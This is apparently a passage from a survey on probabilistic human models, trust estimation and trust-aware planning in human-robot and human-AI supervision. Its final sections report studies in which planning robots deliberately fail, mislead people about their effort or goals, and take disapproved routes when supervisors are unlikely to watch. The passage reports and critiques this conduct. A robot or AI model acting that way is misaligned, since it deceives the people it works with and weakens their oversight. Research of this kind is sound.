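The zone-free mission illustrates the effect of such a region. Its flying time is 300 + 120/q time units, where q is the probability that the operator picks r9 at w2. If the data show only that q lies between 0.10 and 0.25, the flying time lies between 780 and 1,500, so the mission is guaranteed to take at most 1,500. A larger region makes the plan robust to more kinds of operator but weakens the guarantee. The guarantee does not hold for an operator whose behaviour falls outside the region.

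The worst corner also shows the analyst where to collect more data. In the example, the worst corner is an operator who picks r9 only 10% of the time. If observation shows that no operator picks it less than 15% of the time, the guaranteed time falls to 1,100. Better data on how the operator divides the remaining choices among r5, r6 and r7 would not change the guaranteed time. Feng and colleagues recommend repeating this cycle of analysis and observation until the guarantee is good enough. Interval MDPs, which a later section covers, apply a similar idea to every probability in a model.

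### Human models from psychology

Fictional numbers are enough to demonstrate a method, but an engineer certifying a system needs better ones. One option is to adopt a model that psychologists have built.

Feng and colleagues considered cognitive architectures, which are general computer models of human perception, memory and action, but found that they were not in a form suited to computing policies. In *Correct-by-Construction Advanced Driver Assistance Systems based on a Cognitive Architecture*, Eiras, Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska (2019) addressed this by turning a driver model from the ACT-R architecture into a Markov chain. The driver model steers and brakes by fixed rules, keeps track of nearby cars and decides whether to change lanes. The probability of moving out to overtake falls exponentially as the time gap to the car in front grows, and random noise represents the driver's misjudgement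 of distance. To keep the number of states manageable, the team computed each lane change in advance and stored it as a single transition.

Adding a driver-assistance system turns the driver model into an MDP. The system can suggest changing lanes, staying or slowing down, and can make small corrections to steering and speed. A number γ between 0 and 1 describes how responsive the driver is to suggestions. If the driver would change lanes unprompted with probability p, a suggestion to do so raises the probability to γ + (1 − γ)p. For example, if p = 0.2 and γ = 0.5, the probability rises to 0.6.

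In one scenario, the driver is travelling at 25 metres per second and comes up behind a car 50 metres ahead travelling at 15. The computed probability of a crash is 0.489 without assistance and 0.242 with it. Drivers approach slower traffic like this every day and far fewer than half of them crash, so the absolute figures cannot be right for ordinary drivers. The comparison may still be useful, but only if whatever inflates the probability of an unassisted crash does not also inflate the benefit of assistance. Eiras and colleagues leave validation against real data to future work. A cognitive architecture needs little new data, because much of the model comes from earlier experiments, but it becomes unreliable where the new task differs from those experiments. In this case, nobody had measured how drivers respond to the suggestions.

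Psychology also models people with tables of action values, which give a score to each possible move in each situation. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Complex Cognitive Tasks* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2016) uses these tables to model people who walk along a pavement, avoid obstacles and pick up litter. Each task has its own table, based on the distance and angle to the nearest relevant object. A weighted sum of the tables gives a score each for turning left, going straight on and turning right. The probability of each move is proportional to e^(score/τ), where τ, the "temperature", sets how variable people's choices are.

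In one situation from the study, the scores are 0.53 for left, 0.66 for straight on and 0.30 for right. At a temperature of τ = 0.075, the walker goes straight on with probability 84%, left with 15% and right with 1%. At τ = 0.5, the probabilities are 44%, 34% and 22%. An analyst with good tables of scores can therefore still get much of the walker's behaviour wrong if the temperature is a guess.

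The tables are also incomplete. In that situation, the walker was equally far from two obstacles, and the tables do not specify which one counts. Using the other obstacle raises the probability of going straight on at τ = 0.075 from 84% to 99%. Junges and colleagues leave such ties open and compute the lowest and highest probability of reaching the goal. The difference between the two shows how much the missing information affects the result.

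Adding a robot makes the model a stochastic game, in which the robot's policy must work however the ties turn out. On an 8 by 8 grid, the game had 16 million states and took about 20 hours to build and three more to analyse. An 11 by 11 grid took 198 hours to build. As an MDP, in which the robot's policy also settles the ties, the 11 by 11 grid took only 19 seconds to build, but four hours to analyse. Using an MDP brings back the problem of the open choices, because the solver can resolve every doubt about the person in the robot's favour.

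Model checking exposed faults in the tables. The simulated people walked in wavy lines, because the tables reward reaching the next point on the path and do not penalise detours. They also often walked off the edge of the grid, which the tables do not account for. There were no data on how people avoid a moving robot, the most important situation for a robot that shares a pavement with them, so the team had the simulated people either ignore the robot or treat it as a stationary obstacle. Tables of this kind need detailed recordings of people doing the task, and they fail in situations the recordings do not cover.

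### Experts, logs and experiments

Where nobody has recorded the behaviour, engineers can ask experts. Zheng, Bolton and colleagues did this for pharmacies in *The development of a next-generation human reliability analysis* (2020). As Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe it, the method converts expert estimates of working conditions and mental demands into error rates, which become the probabilities of a Markov chain. An analyst can use the chain to compare a pharmacy's present procedure with alternatives before anyone tries them. *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior* (Bolton, Zheng and Kang, 2021) addresses the same need for system analyses in general.

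Expert estimates are hard to check. Zheng and colleagues cite an estimate that about 25% of medication errors go undocumented and unreported, and add that almost all community pharmacies are private and need not share their error data. If a quarter of errors are missing, a true rate of 1% would appear as 0.75% in the records, and experts who rely on those records will probably guess too low.

Logs avoid this problem when the machine itself records what the person does. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2015), in *A Data-Driven Behavior Modeling and Analysis Framework for Diabetic Patients*, collected about a month of data from each of 55 people with insulin pumps. At mealtimes the pump recommends a dose, and the user accepts or changes it. The team calculated how often each patient followed, raised or lowered the recommendation, and had an algorithm sort the patients into four groups. These are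 the average probabilities in each group:

| Group | Follows the dose | Raises it | Lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.30 |

Chen and colleagues call these groups types of trust, but they measured reliance. A patient may raise the dose out of distrust of the pump, or because of a large dessert that the pump has no record of.

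The team combined such habits with a model of each patient's blood sugar and analysed the result in PRISM. One patient in group 2 had dangerously low blood sugar in 6.9% of readings. With group 1's habits, the model predicted that this would fall to 0.02%, while readings that were too high would rise from 8.4% to 10.3%. This assumes that the patient would change only the doses. If the patient had been raising doses to make up for snacks not entered into the pump, adopting group 1's habits could do harm. Logs record what people did under particular conditions, and a model needs further assumptions to predict what they would do under different ones. Logs can also contain too little data. Chen and colleagues described each patient's meals with a table of 48 probabilities, too many to compare directly across 55 people, so they had to group the patients in two stages.

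An experiment lets the analyst choose the conditions. In *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, Elfar, Zhu and colleagues studied operators who help a drone detect false GPS signals by comparing its camera picture with the map. In a simulator, 36 participants made 641 such comparisons, and about 17% were wrong. Participants who compared road patterns were wrong 15.0% of the time, compared with 19.3% for landmarks and 20.4% for terrain.

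The model needs an error probability for each pair of places, and 641 comparisons cannot cover them all. The team therefore ran a survey in which people rated how similar two aerial pictures looked, and trained a program to predict the ratings from features such as road patterns. They used the predicted similarity as the probability of a correct answer. This is reasonable, but the survey respondents were not flying drones at the same time, so their ratings may not reflect how accurate a busy operator would be.

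The model is a game, but here the drone's opponent is the attacker who falsifies the signals. The operator's answers are probabilistic. The drone cannot know whether it is under attack, so in the model it plans several moves before the attacker's moves take effect. The drone had no guaranteed chance of reaching its target under the worst possible attack unless the operator could make more than four comparisons.

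Elfar and colleagues leave workload and skill out of the error probabilities, and assume that repeating a comparison does not change the odds of an error. However, their follow-up test suggests that time pressure matters. Participants had to pick which of two pictures was less likely to be confused with a third. Those with enough time tended to pick the picture from the route the model rated as safer, while those under a tight time limit showed no clear preference. The latter group explained that they had mostly picked the upper picture because they had no time to look at the lower one.

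A model can account for such factors by including them in its state. *Stochastic Decision-Making Framework for Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Applications* (2026) uses a POMDP whose state includes the worker's emotion and current activity, as well as the tasks, the robot's activity and the distance between worker and robot. But each added factor divides the data further. If Elfar and colleagues had split their 641 comparisons by two levels of workload, three of skill and ten repetitions, each combination would have had about eleven. An error rate of 17% estimated from eleven comparisons has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

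## Adding trust to the model and estimating it from data

How a person acts towards a machine can depend on their whole history with it. A supervisor who has just seen a robot break a glass may watch closely as it carries the next one, while a supervisor who has seen it deliver ten glasses safely may not look up. Modelling this dependence directly would require a separate state for every possible history. To avoid this, researchers add trust to the model and assume that the past affects the person's next action only through their current trust in the machine. The model can then track the level of trust instead of the full history.

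Summarising the history as a trust level makes the human model much smaller, even for a small task. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018; not the Chen of the insulin-pump study) describes a person and a robot arm clearing three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it carry on or steps in and moves the object by hand. Each turn ends in success, failure or an intervention. By the time one object is left, there are 1,620 possible histories, even if the bottles count as identical. If trust on a scale from 1 to 7 summarises the history, the human model needs only 21 cases, one for each combination of trust level and type of object remaining.

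Written out, the assumption is

P(act | situation, history) = P(act | situation, trust)

The Markov property holds only if two people with the same trust in the same situation behave alike, no matter how each came to that level of trust. The evidence on whether real people behave this way is mixed.

### Beliefs: estimating trust from behaviour

Because trust is hidden, models that include it are usually POMDPs. A POMDP extends an MDP with a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state. The controller keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible value of the hidden part of the state, and updates it after each observation. The policy chooses actions based on this belief.

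The delivery study by Mangalindan and colleagues supplies numbers for an example. Its participants played hospital staff who had medicines to count. For each delivery they either sent a robot alone or steered it themselves. In the fitted model, trust is high at the start with probability 0.06. On a simple delivery to one room, a person with high trust always sends the robot, and a person with low trust sends it with probability 0.51. Suppose the person sends the robot and it succeeds. The belief changes in two steps:

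1. The person's choice is evidence about trust. The probability that trust is high becomes 0.06 × 1 / (0.06 × 1 + 0.94 × 0.51) = 0.11.
2. The success may change trust. High trust stays high and low trust becomes high with probability 0.21, which gives 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.21 = 0.30.

Step 1 changes the robot's belief about the person's trust, not the trust itself. Two more deliveries of the same kind raise the belief to 0.57 and then 0.78.

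If the person now steers the robot on a simple delivery, the belief drops from 0.78 to zero, because the fitted model gives high-trust people zero probability of doing this. Sixteen participants are a poor basis for such certainty. If high-trust people sent the robot 97% of the time, the belief would fall only to 0.18. Estimated probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 do little harm in a simulation, but in a belief update they override all earlier evidence, so a modeller should adjust them to be slightly above 0 or below 1.

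### The trust-POMDP

The model by Chen and colleagues, called the trust-POMDP, has a rule for how trust changes and a rule for how trust affects behaviour. Trust θ changes according to

θ′ ~ N(α_e θ + β_e, σ_e)

This means the new level follows a normal distribution whose mean is a linear function of the old level and whose standard deviation is σ_e. The subscript e stands for the event that just happened, such as "the robot moved a bottle" or "the person intervened on the glass", and each event has its own α, β and σ. With invented values of α = 0.8 and β = 1.4 for a success, average trust would go from 4 to 4.6, or from 6 to 6.2. In the values fitted to data, successes also raised trust by less when it was already high. Failures lowered it, and by more when it was high. After an intervention, trust stayed the same or fell slightly.

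The rule for behaviour takes account of the stakes. The team gains 1, 2 or 3 points when the robot moves a bottle, the can or the glass. A failure costs nothing for a bottle, 4 points for the can and 9 for the glass, and an intervention always scores zero. Trust determines b, the person's own estimate of the robot's chance of success with that object:

b = S(γθ + η), where S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The constants γ and η differ between objects. The person then lets the robot carry on with probability

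P = S(b × reward for success + (1 − b) × reward for failure)

This is a softmax rule like the one in the pavement-walking model, but without the temperature parameter. It gives the following probabilities of letting the robot carry on.

| Object | If the person puts success at 50% | If the person puts success at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 62% | 71% |
| Can | 27% | 80% |
| Glass | 5% | 86% |

Trust therefore matters most for the glass and hardly at all for the bottles. The table also shows a flaw in the formula, which predicts that even a person certain of success lets the robot take a bottle only 73% of the time, compared with 95% for the glass. Without a temperature parameter, the consistency of people's choices in the formula depends on the number of points at stake. In the trials, participants let the robot take bottles even when they trusted it little.

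### The data and the two trials

To fit the model, Chen and colleagues recruited 231 people online and got usable data from 222. Each participant watched videos of the robot reaching for the objects and chose whether to intervene. The robot always succeeded in one round of data collection and often failed in another. Before the task and after every object, participants answered four questions from a questionnaire by Muir: how predictable the robot was, how much they could count on it, how much faith they had that it would cope with similar situations, and how much they trusted it overall. Chen and colleagues used the average answer, on a scale from 1 to 7, as a noisy measurement of trust.

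The team compared this human model with one that ignores trust and has a fixed b for each object. The log-likelihood, a measure of fit that is better closer to zero, was −153.37 with trust and −156.40 without, so the data are about 20 times as probable under the trust model. But that model has at least three more parameters, since it needs a γ and an η for each object instead of a single b. Akaike's criterion, a common correction, deducts one unit of log-likelihood per parameter, which almost exactly cancels the gain. On this evidence alone, a modeller could reasonably leave trust out.

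The trials provide stronger evidence. The trust-POMDP's policy was to take the bottles first and the glass last, by which time trust should have grown. The comparison policy, based on the human model without trust, started with the glass, which was worth the most. In an online trial with 201 people, those who saw the trust-POMDP's policy intervened 31% less often on the glass and 54% less often on the can. In a laboratory trial with a real robot and 20 people, interventions fell by 71% on the glass and to zero on the can. With ten people in each group, a 71% fall must be from seven interventions to two, which might be luck (p = 0.07 in an exact test). The evidence for a difference in total points is stronger, with p = 0.006 online and p = 0.004 in the laboratory.

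If people ignored the past, the order of the objects would make no difference, so the trials are good evidence that the past matters. They are weaker evidence for trust, because a model that only counted the robot's successes would also put the glass last.

The robot never failed in either trial, so every intervention was a mistake, and a policy that led people to trust the robot far too much would have scored just as well. Chen and colleagues also computed policies, some with deliberate failures, for a robot that usually drops the glass, but they tried these policies only on simulated people.

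### Following advice in proportion to trust

Some models assume more simply that people follow advice with a probability equal to their trust. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) applied this rule to 54 students who searched a simulated town for gunmen. At each of 40 sites, a program recommended whether to send in an armoured robot first. Using the robot protects the searcher but takes about 15 seconds.

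People who do not simply follow the advice decide for themselves, and may reach the same answer. The full rule is therefore

P(person does as recommended) = t + (1 − t)q

where t is trust on a scale from 0 to 1, and q is the probability that the person's own judgement agrees with the advice. A softmax over the person's expected rewards gives q. With t = 0.6 and q = 0.5, for example, the person does as recommended 80% of the time. An analyst who leaves out the second term will underestimate how often people comply.

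The averages in this study fit the full rule. In one condition, mean trust was 0.73 and participants followed the recommendation at 36 of the 40 sites; in another, mean trust was 0.42 and they followed it at 28. The rule reproduces these figures if q is about 0.63 and 0.49, both plausible values. But this is a weak test, because some value of q will reproduce any agreement rate of t or higher.

A bigger concern for safety work is that the first term does not depend on the stakes. Under this rule, someone with trust of 0.9 follows the advice at least 90% of the time, whether bad advice would waste a few seconds or kill someone. Under the trust-POMDP's rule, the same person can be relaxed about a bottle and careful with a glass, so it is the better starting point when some errors are much worse than others.

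Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) adopted the rule in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, a study of 12 people, because it prevents a simulated robot from manipulating trust when the robot and the person have the same values. Under an earlier model of behaviour, the robot could manipulate trust unless its designers added a reward for gaining it. This property is convenient for designers, but it is not evidence that people behave as the rule assumes. If people can be manipulated in the way the earlier model predicts, a model built on the new rule will not reveal that weakness in the system.

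### Trust and self-confidence

Whether a person hands over a task also depends on how well they expect to do it alone. An older idea is that people rely on automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves. Several models therefore use only the difference between the two.

Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023), in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, cite evidence against predicting reliance only from the difference between trust and self-confidence. In one signal-detection task, people relied on the system even though they trusted it less than themselves. Another study suggests that operators with high trust and high self-confidence tend to prefer more automation, even though the difference between the two may be zero. A model that keeps only the difference cannot distinguish these operators from people who doubt both the machine and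 themselves.

Their own model is a POMDP with four hidden states, one for each combination of high or low trust and high or low self-confidence. The next levels of trust and self-confidence each depend on the current levels of both. The help the automation gives and the person's score in the previous round also affect the transitions. The team estimated the probabilities from the behaviour and self-reports of 340 people who played a computer game with automated assistance.

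This model needs the larger sample because it has more transition probabilities to estimate. A model with two levels of trust needs two for each combination of inputs, one for each present level. This model needs eight, because trust and self-confidence each have a transition probability in each of the four states. It describes people but has no reward and computes no policy for the machine, which the team leaves to later work.

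### Measuring trust

All these models depend on a measurement of trust, or at least on a check that the hidden state represents trust. An algorithm that fits a hidden state to people's choices finds whatever best predicts those choices, which might be trust but could also be boredom or a habit of pressing the left-hand button.

Mangalindan and colleagues compared the model's trust estimates with participants' own ratings of their trust in the robot, given after every delivery on a scale from 1 to 10. They averaged ratings and estimates over three deliveries at a time and fitted a curve to the medians. The model's probability of high trust is about 0.16 at a rating of 3, 0.50 at 5 and 0.89 at 8, so the hidden state follows reported trust on average. But medians don't show how much people vary, so the check gives less assurance about an estimate for any one person.

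Questionnaires also differ. *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) uses two questionnaires to compare trust in a responsive robot and an ordinary one among 24 people. The responsive robot scored higher on both, by 16.3 points on one and 14.2 on the other. But the same statistical analysis accounted for 42% of the variance in one set of scores and 64% in the other, and one questionnaire had fixed answer options while the other had a slider. A threshold such as "trust above 60" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which questionnaire it came from.

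Asking people about their trust also interrupts them. In the survivor-search study by Williams and colleagues, participants pressed a button whenever their trust went up or down, and the simulation paused if they had reported nothing for 45 seconds. This is acceptable in an experiment but not in a car on a motorway, so a deployed system has to rely mainly on behaviour. Some people's behaviour is uninformative, however. In *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2026) put 20 people in a driving simulator with an automated car of SAE Level 3. Three of them never switched the automation on or off during the part of the drive used to fit the model. The researchers excluded these three because they could not tell from the data what would make them switch.

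### Is trust one number?

Chen and colleagues describe representing trust as a single number as a limitation of their model, and suggest that separate values for a machine's different functions might be more accurate. For example, a person may trust a robot to handle bottles but not glasses. The trust-POMDP accounts for this indirectly by using a separate γ and η for each object, but a success with a bottle still raises trust in everything the robot does.

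People can also trust a machine for different reasons. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, uses Lee and See's distinction between performance (how well the machine does), process (whether the person understands how it works) and purpose (what it is for). The search study by Bhat and Shi shows why purpose can matter. Its program counted advice as successful only if it served the participant's own balance between health and time. When the program had no prior information about that balance, average trust was 0.42 if it kept to fixed priorities and 0.65 if it learned and adopted the participant's. Team performance did not differ significantly. A model in which only the robot's technical success changes trust would not capture this difference.

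In their driving simulator, Jeevanandam and Jain estimated perceived risk and workload alongside trust, and found that the factors behind reliance vary from person to person. One participant tended to use the automation when trust was above 0.65 and perceived risk was below 0.3, on scales from 0 to 1, regardless of workload. The method estimates a range for each factor instead of a probability, and refits the model when a new self-report is inconsistent with it. For 11 of the 15 people analysed, at least 75% of later self-reports were consistent with the estimated range. For two people, only half were, because they behaved differently later in the drive.

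Those consistency figures mean less when the range is wide, because a wide range is easier to agree with. Two of the participants with a perfect record had ranges that covered more than a third of all possible values. Another had a range that covered less than 0.5% of them, which makes that perfect record far more impressive.

*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) models a driver who repeatedly meets an automated car during lane changes. It splits the driver's hidden state into a short-term strategy that can change quickly and a long-term belief that changes slowly. This separates a driver who is in a hurry today from one who has learned that the automated car always gives way.

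The right set of variables depends on the system. A practical way to decide whether to add a variable is to check whether it improves predictions of behaviour for people whose data were not used to fit the model. If it does not, the extra probabilities that have to be estimated only add error.

### Does trust have the Markov property?

If trust summarises the past, its next value should depend on its present value and the latest event, but not on earlier values. Williams and colleagues tested this by fitting one model in which the next level of trust depends on the present level, and another in which it also depends on the level before that. For all 51 participants, the two models made nearly the same predictions.

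This supports the Markov assumption, but earlier levels of trust may add little because the model's other input, the autonomous system's performance, already contains a good deal of history. The team defined performance as the recent rate of finding survivors minus a long-term average. The best window for "recent" was 30 seconds for the population as a whole and up to 120 seconds for some individuals. The state of an MDP built from this model would therefore also need to include the finds within the window, the total so far and the time elapsed.

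In the table-clearing trials, however, Chen and colleagues found that a success raised trust more when it came early in the task, which they link to the primacy effect, a tendency to give more credit for early successes. This can still fit their model. Trust is usually lower at the start, and the Markov property allows a success to have a larger effect when trust is lower. In the invented example above, a success adds 0.6 to trust at level 4 but only 0.2 at level 6. Refuting the model would require showing that the same success affects people with equal trust differently at different points in the task.

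Failures are harder to model. Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Desai and others in which early failures led to much lower trust than late ones. In the trust-POMDP, a failure lowers trust more when trust is high, usually later on, and its effect fades as other events follow. The model would therefore tend to predict lower final trust after a late failure than after an early one. Part of the discrepancy could come from averaging trust over a whole session, because an early failure leaves more time for trust to be low.

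Bhat and Shi use a model in which early events change trust more than later ones by design. Trust follows a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β. A success adds a fixed amount to α, a failure adds a fixed amount to β, and average trust is α/(α + β). If both start at 2 and each event adds 1, the first success raises average trust from 0.50 to 0.60. After ten successes, the next one raises it only from 0.86 to 0.87. Average trust alone is not Markov, because a person at 0.60 after one event will react more strongly to the next than a person at 0.60 after thirty. α and β together are Markov, so the state must include both numbers but not the whole history. The order of events does not affect the final level, so this model would not reproduce Desai's result either if that result concerns final trust.

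People also differ in how their trust responds to performance. Williams and colleagues sorted their participants into three groups. About 59% reacted similarly to good and poor performance, 33% lost trust quickly and regained it slowly, and 8% lost it slowly and regained it quickly. Models fitted to the two smaller groups had a lower worst-case error on new data than models fitted to each individual, probably because the individual models picked up quirks of a single session. A designer could include the group as a hidden, constant part of the state and use the belief update to infer which kind of supervisor is present.

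### Trust after a failure

A machine can influence what a failure does to trust by what it tells the person. After each failed delivery in the study by Mangalindan and colleagues, the robot displayed one of four kinds of message. These are the estimated effects:

| Message | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| Long explanation, with the remedy | 0.74 | 0.10 |
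| Apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Denial of fault | 0.88 | 0 |

Denial preserved high trust best, but only the long explanation and the apology restored low trust. The message that leaves trust highest therefore depends on the robot's estimate of the probability that trust is high. The long explanation is best when that probability is below 0.42, and denial is best above it. The team advises against denial when the robot was at fault. Without denial, the short explanation is best above 0.53. These thresholds are rough because they come from 16 people. Each delivery also used a robot with a different name, so the figures describe trust in a fleet of robots more than trust in the one that failed.

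Higher trust was not clearly a good thing in this experiment. A successful autonomous delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering the robot by hand earned a safe 30. The robot succeeded 75% of the time, so an autonomous delivery earned 12.5 points on average. It would have needed a success rate of about 87% to match steering by hand. Judged by points alone, people with low trust were better calibrated, and any message that restored their trust encouraged them to rely on a robot that earned less than they could by steering. The score leaves out the effort of steering, which might justify some of the reliance. Still, a model that rewards a robot for repairing trust also needs to include the robot's true success rate.

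### When trust rises and checking falls

The risk in the five-task example came from supervisors who check less as their trust grows. Recent studies of people who supervise AI software report a similar pattern but do not establish its cause.

In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 13 people at an industry laboratory corrected faulty plans that a language model had written for a team of AI agents. Before the session, they rated their trust in the accuracy of information from language models at 3.6 on average, on a 7-point scale. Afterwards, they rated their trust in the planner's automatic functions for merging and splitting steps at 5.5. Because the questions differ, the 1.9-point gap does not measure a rise in trust. As the sessions went on, the researchers saw participants go from checking intermediate results to accepting answers that looked plausible.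 The researchers attributed this to fatigue and a rush to finish the sessions, which lasted between 70 and 171 minutes.

Fatigue and trust need separate variables because they have different remedies. If people check less because they are tired, the state needs a counter like the one in the drone study, and a break should restore their attention. A break will not help people who check less because they trust the planner more, but seeing it make a mistake might. A model that contains only trust will represent both effects as changes in trust, and may then predict that a tired supervisor becomes vigilant again after the planner makes one error.

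Software developers provide larger samples. In the survey *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), 36% of respondents said they often trust their AI tools more than themselves, and 47% disagreed. Heavier users reported slightly more trust, but concern about relying on the tools too much was the same at all levels of use. The survey was taken at one point in time, so it cannot show whether use builds trust or trust leads to use.

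*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 developers over time, across 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines. Growing over-trust could explain both changes, but so could better code, because the agents were updated during the same period. Planting known errors in the code would help to separate the two explanations. If experienced reviewers caught fewer of the same errors, better agents could not be the reason. This test would also measure the catch rate at high trust, which none of these studies reports.

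## What a robot does when its plan takes account of trust

The trust models described so far predict how a person's trust will change. A robot that plans with such a model can also choose actions for their effect on trust. To maximise reward, it raises or lowers trust to whatever level yields the most, and the model includes no constraint against misleading the person to do so.

### Failing on purpose

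Chen and colleagues simulated an extension of their table-clearing task in which the robot drops the wine glass with probability 0.9. If the person lets it try, the team scores 3 points with probability 0.1 and −9 with probability 0.9, an average of −7.8. If the person steps in, the team scores zero. The robot must reach for every object eventually and cannot speak, so it does best to reach for the glass when the person is likely to stop it.

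The team then allowed the robot to fail deliberately with any object, and cut the reward for a bottle from 1 point to 0.3. Under the policy that maximises reward, the robot starts with the can to test the person's trust. If the person steps in, trust is probably low already, and the robot goes on to the glass without staging any failures. If the person lets it move the can, trust is probably high, so the robot drops the bottles on purpose to make the person likely to step in at the glass.

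With the smaller reward for bottles, the robot loses at most 0.9 points by dropping all three, which is worthwhile if it makes the person 12 percentage points more likely to take over at the glass. With the original reward, it could lose 3 points, and the increase would have to be 38 percentage points.

A policy that maximises trust reaches for the glass first. Trust is lowest at the start, so the person will probably step in and never see the robot fail. If the robot does fail, it loses less trust than it would later. This policy averaged −1.65 points over 10,000 simulated runs, compared with −1.36 for the policy that maximises reward. The difference is equivalent to about four fewer attempts at the glass per hundred runs.

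A robot should not aim to maximise trust, because trust is useful only when it leads people to rely on the robot for things it does well. With these scores, letting the robot take the glass is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 75% of the time. If it succeeds 10% of the time, any trust that leads people to rely on it does harm. Maximising trust can also lead a robot to hide its failures, or to deny responsibility for them like the delivery robot in the study by Mangalindan and colleagues.

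Only simulated people faced the policy with deliberate failures, and they follow the same model that produced the policy. Chen and colleagues also assume that people do not expect the robot to deceive them. A real person who sees a robot move a can neatly and then drop three bottles in a row might suspect that it is failing on purpose.

A robot that could tell the person that it usually drops glasses might earn up to 2.9 points (2 for the can and 0.9 for the bottles). Failing on purpose is the best policy here only because the robot in this model has no honest way to convey the same information.

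### Steering a trusting person

Chen and colleagues' robot shares the person's goals, but Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, study a robot whose goals may differ from the person's. The person does not know the robot's goals and infers them from its actions. Losey and Sadigh call a person trusting if they assume that the robot never acts to influence this inference. That person's next action then follows from the situation, their own goals and their current belief about the robot. Only the robot's choices remain open, so the interaction, which would otherwise be a two-player game, becomes an MDP that the robot can solve alone.

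In one example, a robot and a person set a table in two rounds. In each round, either can bring up to two plates, but they cannot both carry at once. Each scores one point for every plate on the table, minus a penalty for effort. The robot loses 0.2 points for carrying one plate and 0.8 for carrying two, while the person loses 0.25 and 1.

| The person | Robot brings | Person brings | Robot's score | Person's score |
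|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the robot's effort cost | 2, then 2 | none | 2.4 | 4 |
| Is trusting | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Is wary and expects the cost to be low | 2, then 2 | none | 2.4 | 4 |
| Is wary but has no idea of the cost | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

When the person is trusting, the robot brings one plate and stops. The person concludes that carrying is hard for the robot and brings two more. The robot gains 0.4 points, while the person loses 2 and the table ends up a plate short. A wary person considers that the robot may be misleading them, but this helps only if they already know something about the robot.

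Losey and Sadigh also had ten volunteers balance a simulated pendulum together with a robot. In half the trials the robot began by unbalancing the pendulum so that the person would take over. The volunteers did more of the work in those trials, and the pendulum spent less time upright. They felt they understood the robot about equally well in both kinds of trial, but their agreement that it wanted the pendulum upright fell from 5.60 to 3.45 on a 7-point scale when it began by unbalancing the pendulum. Keeping the pendulum upright was in fact one of the robot's goals, along with getting the person to do the balancing. The study therefore shows that people can be wrong about a robot's goal without noticing. It is weaker evidence that the false belief made them work harder, because a pendulum that the robot pushes over needs more correcting whatever the person believes.

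The paper proposes no safeguard against exploitation. It presents the effect as useful, for example in rehabilitation, where a robot that helps too much can leave the patient passive. In another simulation, where a robot and a person push a table, misleading the person lowered the costs for both.

### Choosing when to surprise the supervisor

A robot can also build up trust to use later. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that does a series of tasks for a supervisor whose map differs from the robot's. For each task, the robot can take the route the supervisor expects or a more efficient one that looks wrong on the supervisor's map. Trust has four levels, and the supervisor watches the robot less often as trust rises.

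The expected route raises trust by one level. The more efficient route also raises it if the supervisor isn't watching, because the supervisor then sees only that the robot reached its goal. In the version the team tested, the more efficient route lowers trust if the supervisor is watching. In most settings, the best policy is to take the expected route at the two lower levels of trust and the more efficient route at the two higher ones.

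From participants' behaviour, the team estimated that supervisors watch 72%, 64%, 52% and 23% of the time at the four levels. With these rates, the model implies that the robot takes the lower-cost route in 85% of tasks in the long run, and does so unwatched in 57% of all tasks.

In the experiment, 79 participants each supervised a robot for ten rounds, and in each round they could either watch it or label images for extra points. Final trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.74 with the trust-aware policy, 0.55 when the robot chose its route at random and 0.39 when it always took the lower-cost route. The combined cost of the robot's routes and the participants' watching was 156 with the trust-aware policy and 3,170 when the robot always took the expected route. Most of that difference comes from a single task, in which the expected route had a cost of 500 and the lower-cost route 19,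 so its size depends more on the maps than on the method.

The team excluded everyone who watched in three rounds or fewer, reasoning that they had seen too little of the robot. The published statistics imply that 52 of the 79 participants remained. The excluded third matter most for safety because they hardly checked the robot. Their choice may also have been sensible, since under the scoring rules watching raised the expected score only if the robot was more than 40% likely to fail.

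Zahedi and colleagues acknowledge assuming that the robot's map was always correct, so complete trust could do no harm in this experiment. For a robot whose map might be wrong, they suggest adding a large penalty for unobserved failures, so that the robot does not build more trust than it deserves. The experiment did not include this penalty. They estimate that supervisors miss 28% of tasks at the lowest level of trust and 77% at the highest, so the expected loss from unseen failures would nearly triple from the lowest level to the highest.

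### The objection that this is manipulation

A dropped bottle falsely suggests clumsiness, and a single plate falsely suggests effort. In both cases the robot stages what the person sees to produce a belief, and the person then acts on that belief. This tactic can backfire. Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi (2023), in *ToP-ToM*, found that a robot concerned only with team performance may use reverse psychology, and they warn that trust will collapse when people discover the deception. They propose adjusting the robot's reward according to its estimate of what the person believes, whether or not that belief is true.

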